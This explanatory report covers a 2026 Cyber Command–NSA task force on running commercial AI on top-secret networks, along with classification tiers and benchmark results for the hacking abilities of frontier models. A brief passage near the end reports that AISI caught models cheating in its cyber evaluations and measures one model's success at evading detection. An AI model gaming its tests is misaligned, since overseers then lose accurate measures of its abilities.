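# US Cyber Command's 2026 task force to put commercial AI on top-secret networks

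## What are Cyber Command, the NSA and their top-secret networks?

United States Cyber Command is the military command that defends the Defense Department's networks and carries out military hacking operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's most sensitive systems. The same general leads both. In May 2026 he told staff about a new joint task force that would study how commercial AI models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, could run safely on their most highly classified networks. There is little public information about the task force. There is much more about the two organizations and the security rules for their networks, but it has a gap at the classification level where the task force is meant to work.

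### Cyber Command

The Defense Department established Cyber Command in 2010 and authorized its standing force of cyber teams, the Cyber Mission Force, two years later. Cyber Command is one of the military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, and its commander answers to the Secretary of Defense. General Joshua Rudd, the current commander, told senators in April 2026 that the command controls nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget. His written testimony, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* (2026), also describes how the command divides its work.

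The Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against foreign hackers, and it does much of this abroad. On what the military calls "hunt forward" missions, partner governments let American teams onto their networks to look for intruders and study their tools and habits. The force then passes what it has learned to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and industry, Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2026 in his written answers to its *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. He counted more than two dozen of these missions in 2025, and over a hundred deployments to more than 30 countries in recent years. The force also acts against the attackers themselves if the president orders it. It has had its own AI task force since 2024, separate from the May 2026 task force.

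The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (the Trump administration calls the department the "Department of War") operates, secures and defends the military's networks. Its commander also directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs critical parts of those networks and writes the security requirements for cloud companies that want to hold Pentagon data. The command would also have to protect any AI model on a Pentagon network.

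Four other headquarters, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, provide cyber operations, including attacks, for the rest of the military. Rudd gave the example of the operation in Venezuela that the Pentagon named Absolute Resolve, in which his personnel combined "cyber effects" with the work of the regional command. The phrase usually means disrupting or manipulating an opponent's systems, but he gave no details. Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, as he understood it, Cyber Command is not allowed to conduct domestic missions and can help defend American power grids or banks only in support of civilian authorities.

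### The NSA

The NSA has two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It collects foreign communications and other electronic signals for policymakers and military commanders. Its cybersecurity work mainly protects "national security systems", which are government systems that hold classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. The agency sets cryptographic standards for these systems and examines them for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use. It also helps protect the companies that make American weapons.

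The two missions call for similar skills. An analyst who understands how a foreign service might break into an American system is well placed to break into a foreign one. But once inside a system, the NSA generally wants to stay hidden and keep listening, while Cyber Command may want to disable something.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, where the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security supervises it, but it also answers to the Director of National Intelligence for its signals intelligence. In September, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency would begin creating five mission centers in October, including one focused on AI. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* relays the account of an unnamed person with knowledge of the plan, who said the reorganization would be completed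 in January 2027.

### One general for both

Officials call the shared leadership the "dual hat". It began in 2010, when the Pentagon housed the new command alongside the NSA so the command could use the agency's people, infrastructure and expertise. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, but Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has independent command systems and the tools to operate separately.

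The Senate confirmed Rudd to both posts in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*. He had been deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific and had spent his career leading conventional and special operations forces. Lieutenant General William Hartman had been acting head of both organizations since April 2025. Rudd decided to set up the task force about two months into the job.

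The main argument for the dual hat is that one leader can make a recurring choice that officials call "gain/loss", weighing a military gain against an intelligence loss while being accountable for both. Suppose the NSA is secretly reading messages on a foreign military's network, and Cyber Command wants to use the same access to shut the network down. Doing so would probably expose the access and end the intelligence. Two separate leaders would have to negotiate or take the dispute to their superiors. Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he saw handling such tradeoffs as one of the arrangement's main benefits, and he cited a study led by General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that had endorsed the arrangement.

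The committee's questions to Rudd also included arguments against having one person lead both organizations. The arguments were that Cyber Command often ruins access the NSA needs for national intelligence, and that it relies on the agency's money and staff. The committee also asked whether the two jobs are too much for one person. Rudd supported combining them, but he was a candidate for both when he replied, so his support is weak evidence for it. He promised only to keep the matter under review.

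Rudd can assign people from both Cyber Command and the NSA to the task force without needing another leader's agreement. The two organizations also have reason to study the problem together because they have shared a lot of infrastructure since 2010. But their legal powers remain separate, and Rudd promised to enforce the agreements that define what each does for the other. So it seems that permission to use an AI model for intelligence analysis would not by itself cover using the same model in a military attack, even on the same computers.

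### Classification and the high side

The US government grades classified information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Confidential is the lowest grade. Information is Secret if its release could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance for its grade, which the government grants after a background investigation.

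To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. Agencies put their most sensitive material, such as how they intercept a certain kind of signal, into compartments. Each compartment has its own list of people whom the agency has formally admitted. Two NSA analysts at neighboring desks can both hold Top Secret clearances and still have no right to open each other's files.

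Computer networks are divided by the same grades. The Pentagon's everyday network, NIPRNet, is unclassified and connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. Top Secret and compartmented material travels on other networks, the best known of which is the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. A user on a classified network cannot open a chatbot's public website, so somebody has to bring the model in and run it on computers inside the network.

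People who work with more than one of these networks call the more highly classified one the "high side" and the other the "low side". The terms are relative, so in an office that uses only NIPRNet and SIPRNet, the high side is Secret. At the NSA, "high side" normally means Top Secret systems.

### Impact levels 6 and 7

Cloud companies encounter this system as "impact levels", the Pentagon's grades for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. DISA defines them by the sensitivity of the information and the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. There were once six levels, but *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015) explains that DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 without renumbering the rest, leaving levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements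 Guide (SRG)* (2025) gives their current definitions.

| Impact level | Information it may hold | How Pentagon users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Unclassified information that agencies must protect by law or policy | NIPRNet |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
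| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet |
| 7 | In common usage, information above Secret; DISA's guide has no definition | Not in DISA's guide |

Level 6 is a demanding standard, and most of its requirements are public. The provider has to dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other clouds, so only a company under contract to a federal agency can offer the service. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells commercially. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a closed environment, in facilities approved for classified work, that connects only to SIPRNet. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's version.

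DISA's guides have nothing comparable for level 7. The 2025 guide covers information only up to Secret and refers readers to other Defense Department policies for anything more sensitive. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6" on cloud services for information above Secret. DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) kept only a note that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services above Secret.

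The Pentagon uses the term anyway. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" as the destinations but defines neither. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explained level 7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

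Judging by how the term is used, "level 7" most likely means Top Secret, probably including compartmented material, under rules that come from Defense Department and intelligence policy rather than DISA's cloud guide. Outsiders can compare a level 6 service with published requirements, but they have no equivalent list of what the government checked when it announces that a company's AI may run at level 7.

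### AI and security terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models lose the label quickly, and a frontier model from 2024 would not qualify now.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement or knowledge, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models closely. Their ordinary customers never receive a copy. Instead, they send requests over the internet to a model on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. That arrangement can't work on a network with no internet connection.

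An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. For example, a chatbot asked why a program crashes suggests causes, while an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again.

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security. For example, an online shop might show each customer's receipt at a web address ending in the order number, without checking who is requesting it. A customer who changed the last digit could then see a stranger's name, home address and purchases. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working way to use it, such as a short program that goes through every order number and saves the results. Exploits against well-defended systems are far harder to build and often combine several vulnerabilities, so few people can write them.

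A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet and even users who install every update are exposed. It presents Cyber Command and the NSA with a choice much like gain/loss. They can keep it secret, since they might use it to enter a foreign network, or report it so that the maker can fix it for everyone, including the American agencies and companies that run the same software.

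## What did Cyber Command set up in May 2026, and how is it known?

In early May 2026 General Rudd sent an internal email announcing a task force of people from Cyber Command and the NSA. He wanted it to study how the military could safely use leading commercial AI models, including on classified ("high-side") systems. Politico first reported the task force on 20 May. Neither organization appears to have confirmed it publicly since, so almost everything publicly known about it comes from that article and other outlets' summaries of it.

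### The email

According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, Rudd sent the email about two weeks before Politico's article, so around 6 May. A Cyber Command officer was to lead the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center was to provide most of the technical expertise. The roles were probably divided this way because the NSA has had the center since 2023 and Cyber Command has nothing comparable.

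Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* quotes Politico's description of the task force's job, which is to study how the Pentagon can safely deploy leading models "in all aspects of its missions" and assess how it could use them on high-side systems. Read literally, "all aspects" could cover anything from translating intercepted messages to breaking into foreign networks. The high-side work is narrower and technically harder, because the models would have to run inside an isolated network. But the wording is Politico's and may only paraphrase Rudd's, so little can be inferred from the exact words.

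### How reliable the story is

The outlets that summarized Politico's article describe its sources and the task force's purpose differently. The table compares The Decoder and Gizmodo with Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive* and ForkLog's *Pentagon Forms Task Force to Deploy Advanced Hacking AI Models* (2026).

| Account | Politico's sources | The task force's purpose | Whose models it might use |
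|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Three people familiar with the effort | Assess safe use; speed up deployment | OpenAI, Google and others |
| Gizmodo | A leaked email and two anonymous people | Study safe use; "weaponize" the models | Possibly Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity Italia | Two people with access to the email | Define safe use; strengthen offensive operations | OpenAI and Google, as examples |
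| ForkLog | Unspecified | Explore safe use; speed up adoption | No company singled out |

The descriptions of the sources are compatible, since Politico could have spoken to three people, two of whom had seen the email. It is unclear whether its reporters had a copy and could check Rudd's exact words, or relied on what those two people remembered or chose to pass on. According to Cybersecurity Italia, the sources wanted anonymity because they had no permission to discuss a program that officials consider highly sensitive, and Rudd neither confirmed nor denied the story.

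All four accounts repeat Politico's report, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it independently. The story is still probably true, because Politico gave specific details that Cyber Command or the NSA could easily have denied, such as which NSA center would supply the experts, and neither seems to have done so.

The task force also fits with Rudd's other actions at the time. He had little background in cyber operations and was ordering reviews of his new command. The Record's *Rudd orders Cyber Command reviews as Pentagon presses reform agenda* describes two: his own 90-day review, due in June, and an outside review by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The article does not mention the AI task force, but this is weak evidence against its existence if officials were keeping it quiet.

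Why Rudd created the task force is less certain. According to Politico, as relayed by The Decoder, the immediate trigger was the arrival of AI models that can find vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers. This fits the timing, since Anthropic had restricted access to such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, the month before.

Mythos may have hurried Rudd along, but it can't explain the whole effort, because Cyber Command was already moving in this direction. On 28 April, about a week before the email, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the command had its first dedicated AI funding and was spending it on trials of commercial AI. It also reported that the command was building infrastructure to let staff switch between companies' models.

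### The companies

None of these accounts reports that Rudd's email named any companies. The Decoder and Cybersecurity Italia both mention OpenAI and Google in their introductions, but refer only generally to Silicon Valley or big technology companies when describing the task force's job. Since both name the same two companies, the names may come from Politico's article, where they could have been examples.

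OpenAI and Google were obvious examples. Axios had reported in April that OpenAI was already working in classified settings and that Google had signed a deal to do the same. In May, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies. Those agreements are separate from the task force. They show whose models the Pentagon could put on classified networks, but not which ones the task force is studying.

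The task force may also consider models from companies without agreements, including foreign ones. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command's infrastructure had to be flexible enough to run a Chinese open-source model if its operators wanted one. But he was describing the command's general plans, and the task force may have stricter criteria for top-secret networks.

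### Studying and deploying

Much of the coverage blurred the difference between studying whether a model can run safely on a top-secret network and putting one there. The Decoder wrote in its headline that Cyber Command "races to deploy" AI, but its summary of the email describes an assessment. ForkLog did much the same.

A study can end with a recommendation to wait or to use a model for some jobs but not others, or it can produce nothing useful. Rudd had earlier asked a group of senior leaders with special operations experience to suggest "quick wins" for the command, and an official told The Record that the result was "a big nothingburger". The AI task force has no reported power to buy a model or to certify one for classified use.

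Gizmodo used the strongest wording, "weaponize". It based this partly on a quote from a retired general, Charles Moore, who mentioned offensive operations, and partly on Anthropic's statement to Politico that it was open to such uses of Mythos. Neither statement describes what Rudd asked the task force to do.

Gizmodo's guess is still reasonable. Attacking foreign networks is part of Cyber Command's job, so a study of "all aspects" of its missions would naturally include it. Novotny's job covered both attack and defense, and he spoke openly to Axios about what the command would need to know if it were to "train a model to go hack an entire country". The task force is probably looking at offensive uses, but this is an inference from Cyber Command's role, and nobody has published an order confirming it.

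### Moore's argument for the task force

Lieutenant General Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, gave Politico the main public argument for the task force. According to The Decoder, he called it a necessity. He said AI tools are becoming essential for spotting threats, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, making decisions quickly and carrying out cyber operations "faster than our adversaries", as quoted by Gizmodo.

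The argument depends on speed, and there is some evidence that attackers are getting faster. In October, Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command and the NSA from 2018 to 2024, cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He said that in 2018, intruders took hours to get from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes, so a security team that needs an hour to respond would often be too late.

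Nakasone also believes defenders have a temporary advantage because foreign adversaries have not yet made full use of AI. If he is right, a slow study would use up part of that advantage. But he sits on the board of OpenAI, which would benefit if the government bought more AI.

The number of attackers could grow too. Anthropic estimated that models comparable to Mythos might be widely available within six to 24 months, and Cybersecurity Italia mentions the worry that such models would let unskilled criminals cause large-scale disruption. Axios reports that Lori Reynolds, a retired lieutenant general who led the Marines' cyber headquarters, expects AI to strain the military's strategy of constantly confronting its opponents online. She says that strategy is based on there being only a small number of sophisticated adversaries.

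These are good reasons for the military to use AI in cyber operations, but it is less clear that they are reasons to put it on top-secret networks. Outsiders have a much harder time reaching an isolated network, so the growing speed and number of attackers matter more for the Pentagon's internet-connected systems. A model can help defend those systems without running on a top-secret network. The case for putting models on top-secret networks probably has to rest on Moore's other points, about decisions and offensive operations. Staff doing that work need to use secret intelligence, which they can't paste into a chatbot on the internet.

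It is also unclear how urgent the need was. Novotny told Axios in late April that Cyber Command's operators were "very well set for what they need right now". He was answering questions about the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, so he had a reason to play down what the command was missing. Still, his statement is hard to reconcile with Moore's talk of necessity. Moore had left the command by then, and nothing in the coverage suggests he had inside knowledge of the task force.

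### Mythos

According to Gizmodo, Politico thought the Pentagon was likely to explore using Anthropic's Mythos. That would be awkward, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, which bars the military from using its products. None of the accounts attributes the prediction to Rudd's email.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had Mythos anyway. Axios listed it among the few agencies with access on 28 April, before Cyber Command set up the task force in May, so the NSA did not get the model through the task force. By August it was relying on Mythos for some of its work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without it. Tests were also underway to see how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign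 networks.

This is close to what the task force is supposed to study. The same experts may be involved, since the task force gets most of its technical knowledge from the NSA. But there is no public evidence that the tests are part of the task force's work, and the NSA could have run them on its own.

### The presidential order

When Politico published its story, President Trump was preparing to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He then postponed it, saying he did not want to hurt the United States in its competition with China. The task force had no direct connection to the order, according to Cybersecurity Italia, although Cyber Command and the NSA stood to play a central part in the government's new cybersecurity plans.

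Trump signed the order on 2 June, nearly four weeks after Rudd's email, so Rudd was not carrying it out when he set up the task force, though he may have known what was in the draft. *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, directing defense and intelligence agencies, including Rudd's, to adopt advanced AI faster.

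Both could affect the AI Security Center. The center was already helping the Commerce Department examine the hacking abilities of new models, and Cybersecurity Italia noted that the order might expand and formalize that work. One of the sources said the whole government was relying on the NSA to understand how to use these technologies safely. If so, the task force has to share its experts with the rest of the government.

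### The public record since May

The public still does not know the task force's name, leader, size or cost. There is also no public deadline for its work or public list of the models it is studying.

Several other groups sound similar, and it is easy to mistake news about them for news about this one:

- The 2024 AI task force belongs to the Cyber National Mission Force, where its job was to help the commander with hard problems, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom’s AI task force housed within its elite cyber unit* (2024).
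- The Pentagon has a task force to get more people using GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to chatbots from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Executive Gov describes it.
- Task Force Lexington is an Army project that began in April 2026. It develops AI agents for jobs such as data engineering, and the general in charge of Army Cyber Command discussed it at a conference in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

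Since May, officials have spoken briefly about AI at the NSA and Cyber Command but have not clearly referred to the task force. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers. Executive Gov's article *Tim Kosiba* notes that such access could include running a model inside a government-controlled environment, as a classified network would require. Kosiba did not say which models the agency already uses.

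In September Cyber Command replaced Novotny with Ronzelle Green, who had led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Current and former officials could not say where the command's AI work was centered, according to The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. One official complained that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", and another person wanted Green to become a "one-stop shop for AI".

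So four months after Rudd's email, the task force had not visibly brought the command's AI projects together. That may never have been its job, or the people who spoke to The Record may not have known about the task force. The same article reports that Cyber Command's budget request for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, but does not link the money to the task force.

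The NSA's reorganization could affect the task force more directly. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that in September Rudd gave the agency 30 days to replace its directorates with the new mission centers. Matishak found it unclear what would happen to some of the agency's newer organizations, or how the changes would affect its relationship with Cyber Command. The AI Security Center would fit into the new AI mission center. If it moved there, the task force's main group of experts would have a new chief within months of starting work.

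## Which AI models prompted it, and how good were they at finding security flaws?

By the time Rudd sent his email in early May 2026, two AI models had shown hacking abilities well beyond those of earlier ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it in British government test results published on 30 April. Politico described such models as faster than the best human hackers at finding vulnerabilities. There is good evidence that they are fast but less that they beat the best humans, and most of the tests were easier than attacking a real, defended network.

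### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more modest claim than Politico, writing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

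Developers had already fixed these three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later that it had found the flaw without revealing it now, so in April outsiders mostly had to take the total on trust.

Better evidence came on 22 May, after Rudd's email, in Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were in fact high or critical.

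Anthropic shared the model with defenders through Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

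Some of that increase may have come from a more intensive search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, it concluded that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but that the gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear because spending on the search had also surged.

Exploits also worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by five of its researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reported results from two new academic tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the developers' fixes, and has to build an exploit for each flaw. Mythos reached the highest level, where an attacker can run any code inside V8, on 21 of the 41. No other model reached that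 level on any of them under the same conditions.

The second test, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws that developers have since fixed and allows two hours for each. Mythos built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The basic version of this test switches off some protections that real systems have.

The ExploitBench results also include one of the few direct comparisons with top human experts. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had once discussed the plan Mythos used with the person who wrote one of the known exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complex. This is a single example, but it suggests that Mythos could sometimes match the best people in the field.

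### OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict limits on hacking requests. It gave vetted defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 version GPT-5.4-Cyber. These versions differ from the ordinary models mainly in which requests they accept, so tests of the ordinary models are probably a fair guide to their abilities.

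OpenAI described four of its own tests in GPT-5.5's system card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's abilities and risks.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Break into a small, self-contained program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text | So high that the test no longer separates strong models |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, consistently and without seeing the code | Slightly better than earlier models |
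| Cyber range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 14 of 15 scenarios; GPT-5.4 passed 11 |
| VulnLMP | Find flaws in widely used, well-protected software and build exploits for them | Credible leads, but no complete exploit |

The scoring on the cyber range was generous, because one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. GPT-5.5 failed one scenario, which required it to impersonate a trusted part of the network and capture other machines' traffic. The two earlier OpenAI models in the comparison also failed it.

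VulnLMP is the closest of the four to the work of a professional vulnerability researcher. GPT-5.5 kept up investigations for days and found what looked like real weaknesses in well-protected software. But it had trouble deciding which leads to pursue, ruling out bugs an attacker could not use, and turning the promising ones into exploits. OpenAI therefore rated its hacking ability "High" but not "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help.

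### The UK's tests

The most useful independent results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It gives each model short tasks, much like OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, and then has it attempt longer attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level short tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

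The main simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with the industrial part.

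GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. The gap is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. OpenAI's system card gives one in ten for a version that AISI tested before release, but with so few attempts, differences of this size could easily be chance.

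AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. So the model Anthropic announced in April was still improving, but outsiders couldn't tell from its name.

AISI also gives models short tasks and tracks the length, in human expert time, of those they can complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. Mythos succeeded every time on all six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to find the model's limit.

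These results still don't establish how the models compare with the best human hackers. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text the models process rather than how long they take, so its scores don't show whether they are faster than people.

### What the tests leave out

"The Last Ones" has no security team watching the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It also starts after the attacker has gained access, and its designers made sure that a path to the end exists. A real network may have no such path, and it will have old equipment, undocumented changes and dead ends. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Scientific American's *What is Mythos,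 Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described the danger as real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

Some tests measured how well GPT-5.5 avoids detection, with mixed results. It passed a scenario in OpenAI's cyber range that temporarily locked the model out if it triggered too many defenses at once, which its two predecessors had failed. But when Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, the model succeeded in only 54% of attempts at evasion, compared with 98% at simulated network attacks and 92% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Evasion probably matters more to a spy agency such as the NSA than to a criminal who wants quick money.

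The models are also weak at judging which flaws matter. A capture-the-flag challenge always contains a flaw worth finding, and ExploitBench gives the model a flaw that experts have already identified. In ordinary software, a researcher has to pick out a few dangerous bugs from many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 struggled with this in VulnLMP, and Mythos overrated the severity of many of its findings.

Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill a test was meant to measure. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, and the models were still improving when they reached the limit. A military or intelligence agency could let them run for longer.

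### Attack and defense

Finding flaws with these models is much easier than getting the flaws fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported and 97 known to be fixed.

Those numbers were early, and Anthropic thought they left out some fixes. Developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But Anthropic also said that some developers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up with the reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Once a fix is released, users still have to install it.

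This delay is the main reason to expect attackers to benefit first. They need only one flaw their target has not fixed. A published fix can also help them, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives models the same information, so Mythos's 21 successes suggest people who are slow to install updates will be in more danger.

AI can also write fixes, though perhaps not as well as it finds flaws. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The model, a public one that Anthropic based on Mythos, produced working code in 59.8% of the tasks but passed the security checks in only 19%. Endor Labs sells security tools and designed the benchmark, and other tests might give a different result.

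AI may favor defenders because they can search their own software before anyone else sees it, and each flaw they remove is gone for all attackers at once. Organizations that control their own code can also fix flaws much faster than volunteers can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects software to become much safer in the long run but sees the period before then as dangerous. It sells AI to defenders, so it benefits if they accept this argument, but its figures on slow repairs do not make its own program look good.

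The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different software. Defenders probably gain first at large companies such as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, which had early access and can fix their own products. Attackers probably gain first against software that volunteers maintain or that users rarely update. These figures count flaws and fixes, not break-ins, so they can't show which effect is larger. Slow repairs leave foreign systems open to the NSA and Cyber Command for longer, but they also leave American systems that run the same software exposed.

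### How quickly rivals caught up

Reports differ on how long Anthropic thought its lead would last. Axios reported that, at launch, Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months, while the longest reported estimate was 24 months. In June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the program, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

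OpenAI caught up faster than any of these estimates. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within a month, though it was still well behind at building exploits, according to the summary of Epoch AI's review. That gap had closed by 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench.

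The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so Astra's training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 more recent flaws in the same software. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, it also built complete attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and at first OpenAI let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

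Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results. In tests on real software and devices with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found new vulnerabilities in a widely used database and a mobile device, among other targets, but it solved none of the hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Astra's success rate at evasion was 52%, about the same as GPT-5.5's, although the two sets of challenges may not be identical.

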